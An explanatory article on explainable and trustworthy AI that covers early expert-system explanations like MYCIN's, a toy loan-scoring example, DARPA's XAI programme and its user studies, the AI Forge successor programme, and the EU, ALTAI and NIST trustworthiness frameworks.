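# Explainable AI and trustworthy AI: making AI decisions understandable to users, operators and managers

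## Why do people need AI decisions explained?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a branch of AI research that tries to explain to people how or why an AI system produced an output. Trustworthy AI is the wider aim of building systems that deserve trust because of qualities such as safety and fairness. Governments and standards bodies run programmes for both. Most of the people these programmes are meant to serve have no training in AI, such as a bank customer whose loan application is rejected, a technician who gets a warning about a worn bearing, or a manager who has to answer for what a team did on a system's advice.

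The need for a separate field comes from the way engineers now build AI systems.

### Written rules and trained models

In a conventional program, a person writes the rules. A bank's programmer might write a rule to refuse loans to anyone who has missed two payments in the past year. Someone chose that number, and a customer could in principle find that person and ask why.

A model, the trained part of an AI system that turns inputs into a prediction, score or text, is made differently. The developer collects past cases, such as old loans with a record of who repaid, and runs a training procedure on them. The procedure repeatedly compares the model's predictions with what happened and adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the errors. The developer chooses the data and the general form of the model, but the training procedure sets the final numbers.

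The problem is most extreme in the largest models. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how deep learning, the method behind chatbots and image generators, works. Data pass through layers of small connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, or "weight", which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. In an image model, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, though no engineer specified either. A developer can print out every weight, but the result is an enormous list of unlabelled numbers, and a single output depends on a great many of them at once. The builders of a system may therefore be unable to explain a given answer. Bengio and colleagues write that the inner workings of these models "remain poorly understood", and that how and why the models behave as they do is often hard to predict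 "even for developers".

People call a model like this a black box because nobody can follow how it works. The term also covers models that are simple enough to follow but kept secret, such as a confidential scoring formula that a vendor sells to banks. Publishing a model would end the secrecy but do little to make a complex model easier to follow.

### What the first explaining programs printed

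The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s are a good test of whether AI decisions would still need explaining if AI systems ran on rules that people could read. These programs stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and chained the rules together to reach a conclusion.

The best known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes printouts of its explanations. When a question appeared during a consultation, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. In one printout, the question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY displayed, in English, the rule the program was trying to apply. Under this rule, three facts about the organism already held, and if the infection began outside the hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged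 to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displayed the next rule in the chain, which used the family to identify the organism. The command HOW displayed the evidence the program had used. When the doctor typed HOW about one laboratory finding, the program printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

These explanations accurately showed the rules the program had run, but not the reasons behind them. William Clancey discovered this problem when he tried to use the explanations to teach medical students. His standard example, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule leaves this out because the program could choose the right drug without it. A student who asked why would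 just see the rule again. Clancey also reports that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. Some of the program's behaviour had no medical reason at all. It tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it often asked one question before another only because someone had typed the rules in that order.

A related program advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. It could print a trace, a step-by-step record of what it had done for a patient. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, points out that several of the steps were bookkeeping, such as adding a thyroid condition to an internal list of reasons, and were more likely to confuse a doctor than to help. The larger fault was that a trace could show what the program did but not why it was reasonable. He compares this to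 baking a cake, where the recipe works whether or not the cook knows what the baking powder is for. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows try the program and noted their questions. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make patients more sensitive to the drug. Another did not understand what the program meant by "stable" kidney function, since the patient's was abnormal but not changing. The trials were informal and the results were not formally analyzed, but a longer trace seems unlikely to have helped either user.

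Explanations were even less helpful in larger systems. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) attributes the failure to the number of rules and the obscure way the program selected among them, and concludes that users need a synthesis of the many inferences behind a decision. MYCIN's successor, NEOMYCIN, improved on this by adding an account of its overall diagnostic strategy, but *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) warns that the surplus of detail might burden the user. DARPA, the US defence research agency, started its own explainable AI programme in 2017. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* takes as its starting point the earlier finding that a summary of a system's inner workings was not a sufficient explanation.

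A MYCIN rule usually had a reason behind it, in a textbook or an expert's head, but a number in a trained model may reflect only a pattern in old data.

### One refusal, five questions

A toy example makes this easier to see. Suppose a lender uses a model with only two features, a feature being one input that the model uses. L is 1 if the applicant has a low income and 0 if not. M is 1 if the applicant has missed payments in the past and 0 if not. The model computes

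Risk = 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.3M + 0.2LM

and the lender refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more. The last term adds its 0.2 only when both features are present. An applicant with neither scores 0.1, one with a low income alone scores 0.3, and one with missed payments alone scores 0.4. All three get their loans. An applicant with both scores 0.8, and the lender turns her down.

Anyone can read this model from end to end, which nobody can do with a modern chatbot. But at least five people have a stake in that refusal, and for most of them the formula is at best a partial answer.

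| Person | What they want to know about the refusal |
|---|---|
| Developer | Does the 0.8 reflect a real pattern in the old loans, or a fault in the data or the code? |
| Loan officer | Should I go along with this or override it, and what do I tell the customer? |
| Operations manager | How often is the model wrong about people like this, and would my team notice? |
| Applicant | Why me, and what would have to be different next time? |
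| Regulator | Did the lender decide lawfully, and can it show how? |

The applicant is an affected person, someone others use AI to make a decision about. She may never see the system. The loan officer is an end user, who works with the system's output and does not need to know how AI works. The officer's counterpart in a factory or control room is an operator, who runs or supervises a process with the system's help and often has minutes to decide, while a bank has days. The operations manager may rarely look at single cases, but decides whether and how the team uses the system and is accountable for the results.

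Their questions differ in scope as well as in subject. A local explanation covers one output, such as why this applicant scored 0.8. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, including which features it uses, how they combine and where it tends to fail. The applicant mostly needs a local explanation and the manager a global one, while the officer needs some of both. In practice, people often combine the two. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), a review of psychological research on the subject, draws on a large collection of cases in which one person explained a complex system to another. Explanations of how a system works often included specific examples, and explanations of single instances often included a generalisation. For example, an officer who tells the applicant that "low income or missed payments alone would have been fine" explains both her case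 and a good part of the model.

The same review found that people most want explanations when something triggers the need, usually a surprise or difficulty reaching a goal. Its list of triggers includes questions that explaining a single score would not answer, such as what the system cannot do and what to do if it gets something wrong. For example, a loan officer may want a long explanation for a baffling refusal but none for one they agree with.

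### How people explain things to each other

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, complained in *Explanation in artificial intelligence* (2019) that researchers in the field had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He thought that the experts who understand a model best are in the wrong position to judge what helps a lay user. He reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain everyday events to one another, and his account has shaped the field since.

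According to Miller, people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative, which he calls the foil. In his example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

In the toy lender example, the right explanation depends on the foil, the case the refused applicant is comparing with her own. If she asks why her brother, who earns as little as she does, got a loan when she did not, the answer is her missed payments. If she is thinking of a colleague who got a loan despite missing payments but earns more, the answer is her income. Both answers are true of the same refusal, but a letter that answers the wrong question will seem evasive or incorrect. Not every question has a foil,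 though. Miller reports an objection from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about and want the whole chain of causes. A regulator reconstructing a decision may well want the same.

People also expect explanations to be selective. Hardly anyone wants the complete cause of an event, and explainers are good at picking out one or two abnormal causes. People would explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals, not by the oxygen in the atmosphere, which was also a cause but is present at every launch. Irrelevant details can also distort people's judgement, as Miller notes, citing experiments by Tetlock and Boettger. Participants predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31, and adding irrelevant facts about him made their predictions less extreme. In a follow-up,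 the effect disappeared among participants who were told that the facts had been selected at random. Apparently people assume that whatever someone mentions must matter. A screen that lists thirty features with a number beside each seems likely to cause the same mistake.

The third part of the account treats explaining as a conversation in which the explainer relies on a guess about what the listener already knows. In one experiment, participants read a police report about a man called George who had assaulted someone in a school fight, then explained the assault to a partner. They chose different causes depending on whether they thought the partner already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight. A fixed printout cannot adapt to what its reader knows. Besides asking WHY and HOW, MYCIN's users could type questions in English, such as whether the program had considered steroids,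 but Clancey notes that its explanations were entirely in terms of its rules and goals.

Miller also reports that people find statistical explanations unsatisfying unless they come with a cause. Models like the lender's can provide only the statistics. Missed payments add 0.3 because, in the old loans, people who had missed payments defaulted more often, but the formula doesn't include what caused those defaults. A lender could make up a plausible cause, and Miller allows that an explainer who wants to create trust may do better with a convincing explanation than with the most likely one. That would not help the refused applicant, because she wants to understand the decision, while the lender wants her to accept it.

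Nearly all of this evidence concerns people explaining things to other people. Miller applies it to machines because, he argues, users tend to attribute human traits to artificial agents and so expect human kinds of explanation from them. This is plausible, but it is an argument rather than a measured result. Researchers still build on his account. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), which deals with systems that link images and text, uses it to connect technical explanation methods with the way scholars interpret pictures.

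### Mental models and reliance

According to the research that Miller surveys, people want explanations mainly to learn how something works so that they can predict it. Psychologists call this understanding a mental model. It can be incomplete, and it can easily be wrong. Clancey argued as early as 1981 that the user of an expert system needs a mental model of its rules, according to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). A loan officer who has seen a few refusals, for example, might come to believe that missed payments alone lead to refusal. The officer would then expect a well-paid applicant with missed payments to be refused, and would be puzzled when the score came out at 0.4 and the loan was approved.

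Mental models matter because people act on them. Reliance means acting on a system's advice, whatever one feels about it. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose the refused applicant's missed payments were a clerical error by the bank. Her M should be 0 and her score 0.3, so she should have the loan. An officer who knows that the model has only two inputs, and that neither alone leads to a refusal, has good reason to check both. An officer who passes the refusal on unchecked shows overreliance, which is following a system's advice when it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that using AI tools can encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's outputs without enough scrutiny. The opposite mistake also costs money, because an officer who overrides sound refusals when the customers seem pleasant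 will approve loans that go bad.

An explanation that only makes people trust a system more does not necessarily help them. Users' trust can also be unstable. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* describes it as a shifting mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, which can collapse when a system makes a mistake that no human would make, such as confusing a turtle with a rifle.

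To tell whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, we need to know when the advice was right, which can be hard in lending. If a loan officer approves a loan against the model's advice and the customer defaults, the lender finds out. If the officer follows wrong advice to refuse a loan, the applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender's records don't show the error.

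## What did the US explainable AI programme promise, and what did it deliver?

The US defence agency DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. One of its goals was appropriate reliance. DARPA paid eleven teams to build AI systems that could explain their decisions, and a twelfth to find research on explanation in psychology that the other teams could use. It also required experiments with people, because explanations are of little use if they don't help people do a better job.

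### The promise to the end user

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), sought new machine learning techniques to help end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One intended user was an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity for further investigation. Another was a test operator who has to decide how to use a new autonomous system on future missions, which is close to an operations manager's decision. The programme was for people who use AI, not for affected persons such as the refused loan applicant.

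David Gunning, the programme's manager, presented the plan to researchers the day after the call came out. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six questions that an explainable system should help its user to answer. For an imaginary drone that breaks off a search and flies home, they might look like this:

| Gunning's question | The drone operator's version |
|---|---|
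| Why did it do that? | Why did the drone turn back? |
| Why not something else? | Why didn't it fly around the bad weather? |
| When does it succeed? | In what conditions does it finish a search? |
| When does it fail? | What makes it give up or miss something? |
| When can I trust it? | Can I send it out tonight without watching it? |
| How do I correct an error? | How do I stop it turning back next time? |

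A local explanation could show the operator why the drone turned back. The operator would need a global explanation to know when the drone fails and when to trust it, and with this knowledge could rely on it appropriately. DARPA was less confident that users would be able to correct errors. On that question, Gunning promised only that the user would know why the system had erred, and he counted correction itself as "extra credit". In the call, DARPA warned that most machine learning techniques of the time could not let users correct mistakes.

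The agency chose two areas for testing, data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, software searches huge collections of video, images and text and recommends items to an analyst. It raises many false alarms, so the analyst must decide which items to investigate further. In autonomy, an operator directs simulated vehicles such as drones, reviews explanations of what they did on a mission, and decides which tasks to give them next. The vehicles are trained by reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error to maximise a score.

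### Three strategies and eleven teams

DARPA assumed that the most accurate models were usually the hardest to explain. It wanted developers to have a range of methods to choose from, and it suggested three strategies.

Deep explanation keeps deep learning but changes the network or its training. For example, the network might learn features that people can name, or a second network might learn to explain what the first one does. The interpretable-models strategy replaces the network with a model that people can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules learned from data.

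In model induction, the researcher leaves the black box as it is, varies the inputs, watches the outputs and builds a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. DARPA's example was LIME, a method published in 2016. Someone who could not see the toy lender's formula could submit four made-up applicants, get back scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and work out that neither low income nor missed payments alone leads to a refusal. A model with thousands of features has too many input combinations to try, so the simpler model can only approximate it.

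Gunning expected to fund eight to twelve development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA chose eleven, and Gunning and Aha describe what each was working on about a year into the programme.

| Team | What it was building | Test area |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Networks that justify their answers, and explanations that take account of what the user believes | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Experiments that add or remove a concept to find its effect on a model, presented as a story | Both |
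| UCLA | Diagrams of how the parts of a scene fit together, which the user can ask about in a dialogue | Both |
| Oregon State | Visual and written explanations of an AI player's moves in a strategy game | Autonomy |
| PARC | A drone simulator with maps that divide a flight into explainable segments | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Ways to trace an action back to the training data that most influenced it | Autonomy |
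| SRI | Answers to questions about images, with the visual evidence for each answer | Analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | A network whose units correspond to concepts, such as the wheels and handlebars of a bicycle | Analytics |
| UT Dallas | Readable probability models that recognise activities in cooking videos | Analytics |
| Texas A&M | Simple models trained to mimic complex ones, applied to news and social media | Analytics |
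| Rutgers | A method for choosing the few examples that best show what a model has learned | Analytics |

Most of these teams tested their systems on public collections of images and text, or on video games and simulators. These are inexpensive and safe to experiment with, but a wrong answer has no consequences for the user, whereas it would for an analyst or a drone operator.

### How to test an explanation

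The Naval Research Laboratory acted as independent evaluator. For the first evaluations, in autumn 2018, it prepared a template for the teams' experiments, with four conditions:

- *Without explanation*: people do a task with the new system, which gives them no explanations.
- *With explanation*: the same system explains every recommendation, decision and action.
- *Partial explanation*: the system leaves out some of the explanation, so that researchers can see which parts matter.
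- *Control*: people use a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

Without the control condition, the results could make an explainable system look better than it is. Suppose operators make the right choice 70% of the time without explanations, 80% with them and 85% with the control system, which is a black box. The explanations helped, but the operators would have done better with the black box.

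The laboratory used the psychology team's model of the explanation process to decide what to measure. William Clancey, who had found the gaps in MYCIN's explanations some forty years earlier, lists the team's members in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and himself. In the team's model, an explanation first has to satisfy the user. It then changes the user's mental model of the system, the mental model affects how well the user does the task, and the experience leads to trust that may or may not be appropriate.

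Each step has its own test. Researchers can check an explanation's quality, which the team called its "goodness", against a list of criteria before anyone uses it, and then ask users how satisfied they are with it. They test users' mental models by asking them what the system will do in a new situation. They measure task performance by counting successes, and assess trust by checking whether users rely on the system appropriately.

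The early steps are much easier to measure than the later ones, and success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A loan officer could find an explanation clear and still wrongly believe that missed payments alone lead to refusal. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) quotes the psychology team as proposing only "by hypothesis" that good, satisfying explanations lead to good mental models.

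### What came out of it

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments in person or by video call. The other 10,800 did the experiments on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Such participants can show whether an explanation makes sense to a lay person, but they are a poor substitute for an analyst who knows the subject.

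Some teams reported benefits early on. According to Gunning and Aha, SRI's first studies showed that its explanations substantially improved people's performance, and Rutgers's examples helped people judge when to trust a model's predictions about familiar kinds of images.

However, nobody can say which team did best. The programme originally planned for every team to tackle common test problems in the second phase, but dropped this in favour of trying many approaches on many kinds of problem. As a result, the three strategies could not be compared directly. The Naval Research Laboratory, under Eric Vorm, instead developed a system for scoring the design of the user studies, including the choice of task, participants and analysis. A team could therefore score highly for a sound experiment even if its explanations had not worked.

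The psychology team also had to give up one of its tasks. DARPA had wanted a computational model of explanation, a program that could predict how well a given explanation would work. The team was supposed to deliver it after two years and then check its predictions against the other teams' experimental results. Developers could have used such a program to compare many versions of an explanation quickly without recruiting anyone. The task proved too ambitious, and the team instead produced descriptive models, which set out the steps of explaining. These models cannot predict how well an explanation will work, so developers still have to test their explanations on people.

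The programme found that training a system to produce explanations sometimes made it better at its main task, contrary to DARPA's assumption that explainability reduces accuracy. This is probably because the explanations give the system more to learn from. A network that has to label a picture "bicycle" and also point to the wheels gets feedback on both, and is less likely to rely on something irrelevant in the background. The programme's managers did not think accuracy would always improve, and did not specify when it would.

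They also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, but in 2021 a system that could adapt in this way was still far off. A result from the Berkeley team suggests that explanation may not be what users want most, because people trusted a system more when it could also take advice from them. That greater trust was not necessarily appropriate. How users can correct a system is the last of Gunning's six questions, and the one about which DARPA had promised least.

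The programme ended with a public collection of its software, papers and lessons. On the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA had promised a library of software modules for building future explainable systems. Such a library is useful to developers, but an analyst or operator would benefit only if a developer put the modules into a product.

### The Oregon State experiment

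One of the programme's most carefully reported studies shows how hard it was to tell whether an explanation had worked. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. Most had played strategy games.

The researchers built a simple game for an AI player, or agent. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map divided into quarters, and each turn it must attack something in one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. It had learned to play by reinforcement learning over 30,000 games.

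Participants saw one of two explanations, both, or neither. The first was a set of saliency maps, pictures that highlight the areas that most affected the agent's predictions. To make them, the researchers changed one thing in the agent's environment, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the predictions changed. They told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

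The second explanation was a set of reward bars. For each possible attack, the agent predicts how many points it will earn from then on, and it chooses the attack with the highest total. The researchers trained it to predict six types of points separately, such as those for destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. If *s* is the situation and *a* an attack, the total is

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

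and each term becomes a bar on the screen. Suppose that attacking the north promises 120 points for harm to enemies and −40 for harm to friends, while attacking the south promises 90 and −5. The totals are 80 and 85, so the agent attacks the south. A participant who sees only the totals learns that the south was slightly better. The bars also show why, since the agent gave up some damage to the enemy to spare its friends.

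All participants went through the same 14 decisions. At each one, they looked at the map, predicted what the agent would attack, and then saw what it did along with whatever explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions, giving a quarter of the marks for each of four basic ideas, with small additions for subtler points and deductions for mistakes.

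People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005, meaning a difference this large would be very unlikely if the explanations had no effect). Either explanation on its own did not significantly improve the descriptions compared with no explanation.

People also learned different things from the two explanations. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent wrongly predicted heavy penalties for hitting its friends even when it was attacking enemies. During training it had sometimes moved at random and hit friends by accident, and its predictions still allowed for this after the random moves had stopped. The saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 who mentioned this, 10 had seen the maps.

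The predictions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group got better with practice. In one case, 77% of participants predicted wrongly. Most expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened a friend, but it attacked an enemy fort. For four of the decisions, at least three-quarters of the people who had no explanation predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little.

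At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both tried to combine several things the maps and bars had shown and predicted the wrong target. At every decision, having both explanations also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. In the 2020 article, Anderson and colleagues called the combined explanation "far from a panacea".

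The game was deliberately simple, and participants had only eight minutes for most decisions, so more practice or a more realistic task might have changed the results. But the gap between describing and predicting matters to anyone working with an AI system, because a drone operator who can describe well how the drone makes decisions but cannot predict what it will do next does not yet know when to step in.

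### A procedure for using explanations

The Oregon State team kept working on the problem and first suspected that the agent was the cause, as Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*. The agent had no model of how the game would develop, so people may have been unable to form a clear picture of its plans because it had none. The team built another agent, for a version of the game StarCraft 2, that looked several moves ahead, and displayed the futures it had considered as a branching tree. In a small study, the 11 participants who saw the tree made 48 comments that drew on the explanations, while the 11 who saw an agent without this ability made 20.

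The researchers then noticed that participants were struggling both to understand the agent and to invent a method for studying it. The team adapted the after-action review, which the US Army has used since the 1970s to learn from exercises. In the AI version, a facilitator explains the task and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the user says what should happen, watches what does happen, explains why, and notes any lessons. At the end, the user draws conclusions about the agent as a whole.

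The final study tested whether the review procedure helped people find flaws in the agent's reasoning. All participants knew strategy games but had no background in AI. They all had the same explanations, but only some followed the procedure. Those who did reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others. Because the extra reports could have been false alarms, the researchers checked the reports against a list of ten known flaws. The people who followed the procedure found significantly more of the ten, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

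This result is stronger than any in the first experiment, and the team got it without improving the explanation. Dodge and colleagues concluded that people have to learn from explanations as they would from a lesson, which takes time and active work. That would help an operator who can review last week's decisions with a colleague more than one who has two minutes to respond to an alarm.

### The psychology team's advice

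Gunning and Aha report that Hoffman, Klein, Mueller and Clancey similarly advised that users need to explore how a system makes decisions and how well it performs, especially in borderline cases, and to see how someone could fool it. An explanation that covers only typical successes would leave out the cases where users most need to judge better than the system.

The team recommended testing people's understanding in more than one way. Anderson and colleagues followed this advice by asking for both predictions and a written description. With only one of the two, they would have reached a different conclusion about the combined explanation. Clancey lists later papers by the team on evaluating people and AI together as a "work system", and on what explainable AI can learn from computer programs that tutor students.

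A manager could apply much of this without knowing how the model works. Before introducing a system, the manager could give staff past cases, including ones the system got wrong, and ask them to predict its output and say when they would overrule it. This would take longer than asking staff whether they liked the explanations, but the manager would learn more.

### From explainable AI to AI Forge

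After the programme ended, DARPA continued to research explanation as part of larger efforts on reliability. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports that the agency spent more than $2 billion on AI from 2018 under a campaign called AI Next, which included explanation among its topics. A later initiative, AI Forward, concentrated on trustworthiness. In 2026 DARPA also returned to written rules. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes a new programme that combines such rules with machine learning, for uses such as medical decisions and supply chains.

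The most direct successor is a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, which the White House told DARPA to lead in the US AI Action Plan. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) dates the plan to July 23, 2025. The reason for the programme was similar to the one given in 2016. As Breaking Defense quotes the plan, engineers understand large language models in general but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake.

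DARPA's response is AI Forge, a joint programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's university research. According to DARPA (2026), the organisers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies in January 2026 to help define the research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a forum of universities, companies and government bodies, run by a nonprofit, that will choose and fund research led by universities. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked possible participants for information.

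The programme uses "interpretability" broadly, to mean making the behaviour, decisions and effects of AI systems understandable to people. NSF wants the research to go beyond explanations in routine settings and reach "operational interpretability". On its page, DARPA promises AI that is "understandable to its operators", so the research is still partly for operators, though it now also addresses hostile attacks and control over autonomous AI.

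By late 2026 AI Forge had defined its research problems but had no results to show. In August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the forum's website, listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The first round, with 15 research challenges, had closed. In late November the GovSignals site listed second-round challenges, including a new area called AI assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The interpretability questions were whether people can detect failures early enough to act, find their causes and learn how to correct them. The site listed no awards and still gave October 23 as the release date for the next schedule.

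## What does trustworthy AI ask for, and where does explanation fit?

DARPA's programme made explanation its main goal. Programmes for trustworthy AI treat it as one of several qualities, because a system with clear explanations can still be inaccurate, unfair or easy to attack. The toy lender's formula is short enough to read aloud, but it doesn't show whether the old loan records were correct or whether the lender had the right to use them.

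Three especially influential lists of what makes AI trustworthy come from the US standards agency NIST, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), and an expert group that advised the European Commission. All three include explanation but also allow for systems that nobody can fully explain.

### The EU's seven requirements

Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, traces the European list to June 2018, when the Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in response to growing ethical questions about the technology. The group's first job was to write ethics guidelines, and it published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019.

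The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) says that trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust. A lawful system complies with the law, and an ethical one also respects values that the law may not cover. A robust system works reliably where people use it, which matters because even a well-meant system can do harm by accident. The guidelines turn these aims into seven requirements, which the table applies to the toy lender.

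| Requirement | What the lender would have to ask |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Can a loan officer overrule the score, and do officers know when they should? |
| Technical robustness and safety | How accurate are the scores, and what do we do if the system fails? |
| Privacy and data governance | Are the payment records correct, and who can see them? |
| Transparency | Can we trace and explain a refusal? |
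| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Does the model turn down some groups more often without good reason? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | What will the system do to our officers' jobs and skills? |
| Accountability | Can an outsider audit the system, and can a wrongly refused applicant get redress? |

Explanation appears only under transparency, but several other requirements are hard to meet without explanation. An officer who doesn't know why the score is high cannot easily tell when to overrule it, and an applicant who doesn't know why they were refused will struggle to show that the refusal was wrong.

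### When nobody can explain the model

The expert group divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means keeping records, including the data and model version used, so that someone can reconstruct a decision later. If the applicant's missed payments were a clerical error, even someone who doesn't understand the model could see from a good log that it received M = 1 and where that value came from.

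Explainability covers both the model's reasoning and the human choices around it, such as why the lender uses a model at all and how much weight its officers give the score. The guidelines call for timely explanations suited to the listener, whether a lay person, a regulator or a researcher. Communication means telling people they are dealing with an AI system, what it is for and how often it makes mistakes.

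The High-Level Expert Group on AI accepted that an AI system's outputs cannot always be explained. For systems where this happens, known as black boxes, the group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) repeats the guidelines' advice that organisations may need other measures, such as traceability, audits and openness about what the system can do, and that the system as a whole must still respect fundamental rights. How much explanation a system needs depends on the context and on how badly an error could hurt someone.

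Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a large neural network. It could log every decision, publish its error rates and let an auditor run thousands of old applications through the model. The auditor might discover that the network refuses reliable borrowers from one district twice as often as those from another. This information would help the operations manager and the regulator, who need to judge the system as a whole. An applicant would still not know why she was refused or what to change before applying again.

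### Two questions about explanation

The group wrote the assessment list to turn the guidelines into questions that an organisation can answer about its own system. It tested an early version in the second half of 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), and the group also interviewed fifty companies. To fill in the final list, the group recommends a mixed team that includes managers, lawyers, buyers and the front-line staff who will work with the system.

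Only two of the questions come under explainability. One is whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users. The other is whether it continuously surveys users to find out if they understand the decisions. The 2019 version also included a question on whether the organisation had tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible, but the group dropped it from the final list. A lender can therefore answer both remaining questions without considering whether it needed a black box.

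The wording of both explainability questions also leaves out the people with the most at stake. The questions are about users, which in a bank most naturally means the loan officers. In its introduction to the questions, the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote that people directly and indirectly affected by a decision must, as far as possible, be able to understand it so that they can contest it. Elsewhere in the list, it calls these people "subjects" to distinguish them from users. A survey is also a weaker test of understanding than the prediction tasks in DARPA's experiments.

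Operators and managers will find more relevant questions under the list's other headings. These include whether users might rely on the system too much and what the organisation has done to prevent it, whether the people overseeing the system have had specific training and can stop it safely, and whether workers understand what it can and cannot do. A factory considering software to detect worn bearings could go through these questions with its technicians before buying it. It would also have to decide what a technician should do when the software gives a low-confidence warning, which is a more practical question than most of those about explanation.

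The online version of ALTAI produces a chart of how well the system meets the seven requirements, along with some recommendations, but nobody checks the answers. Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* cautions that the results rest on the organisation's own assessment, and the expert group does not guarantee that a system with a good chart meets the requirements.

### The American and OECD versions

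NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It is voluntary, like the European guidelines, and covers much of the same ground. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- validity and reliability
- safety for people, property and the environment
- security against attack, and the ability to recover from failures
- accountability, together with transparency
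- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including control of harmful bias

The European group treated its requirements as equally important, but NIST makes validity and reliability the base for the others. A valid system does the job its users need, and a reliable one keeps doing it. This order makes sense for explanation, because a bearing monitor that misses half of all failures isn't fit for use, even with a clear account of each miss. NIST also considers a system's trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so an organisation cannot make up for poor security with excellent explanations.

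NIST also differs in listing transparency separately from explainability and interpretability, which it defines in its own way. It suggests managing the risk from a system that is hard to explain by describing how the system works in terms that suit the user's role, knowledge and skill. A maintenance technician and a plant manager would then get different descriptions of the same monitor.

In August 2026, NIST was still revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework now carries a notice that the agency was instructed under the US AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these topics has much to do with explanation, so its place on the list seems fairly secure. The passages on fairness look more likely to change.

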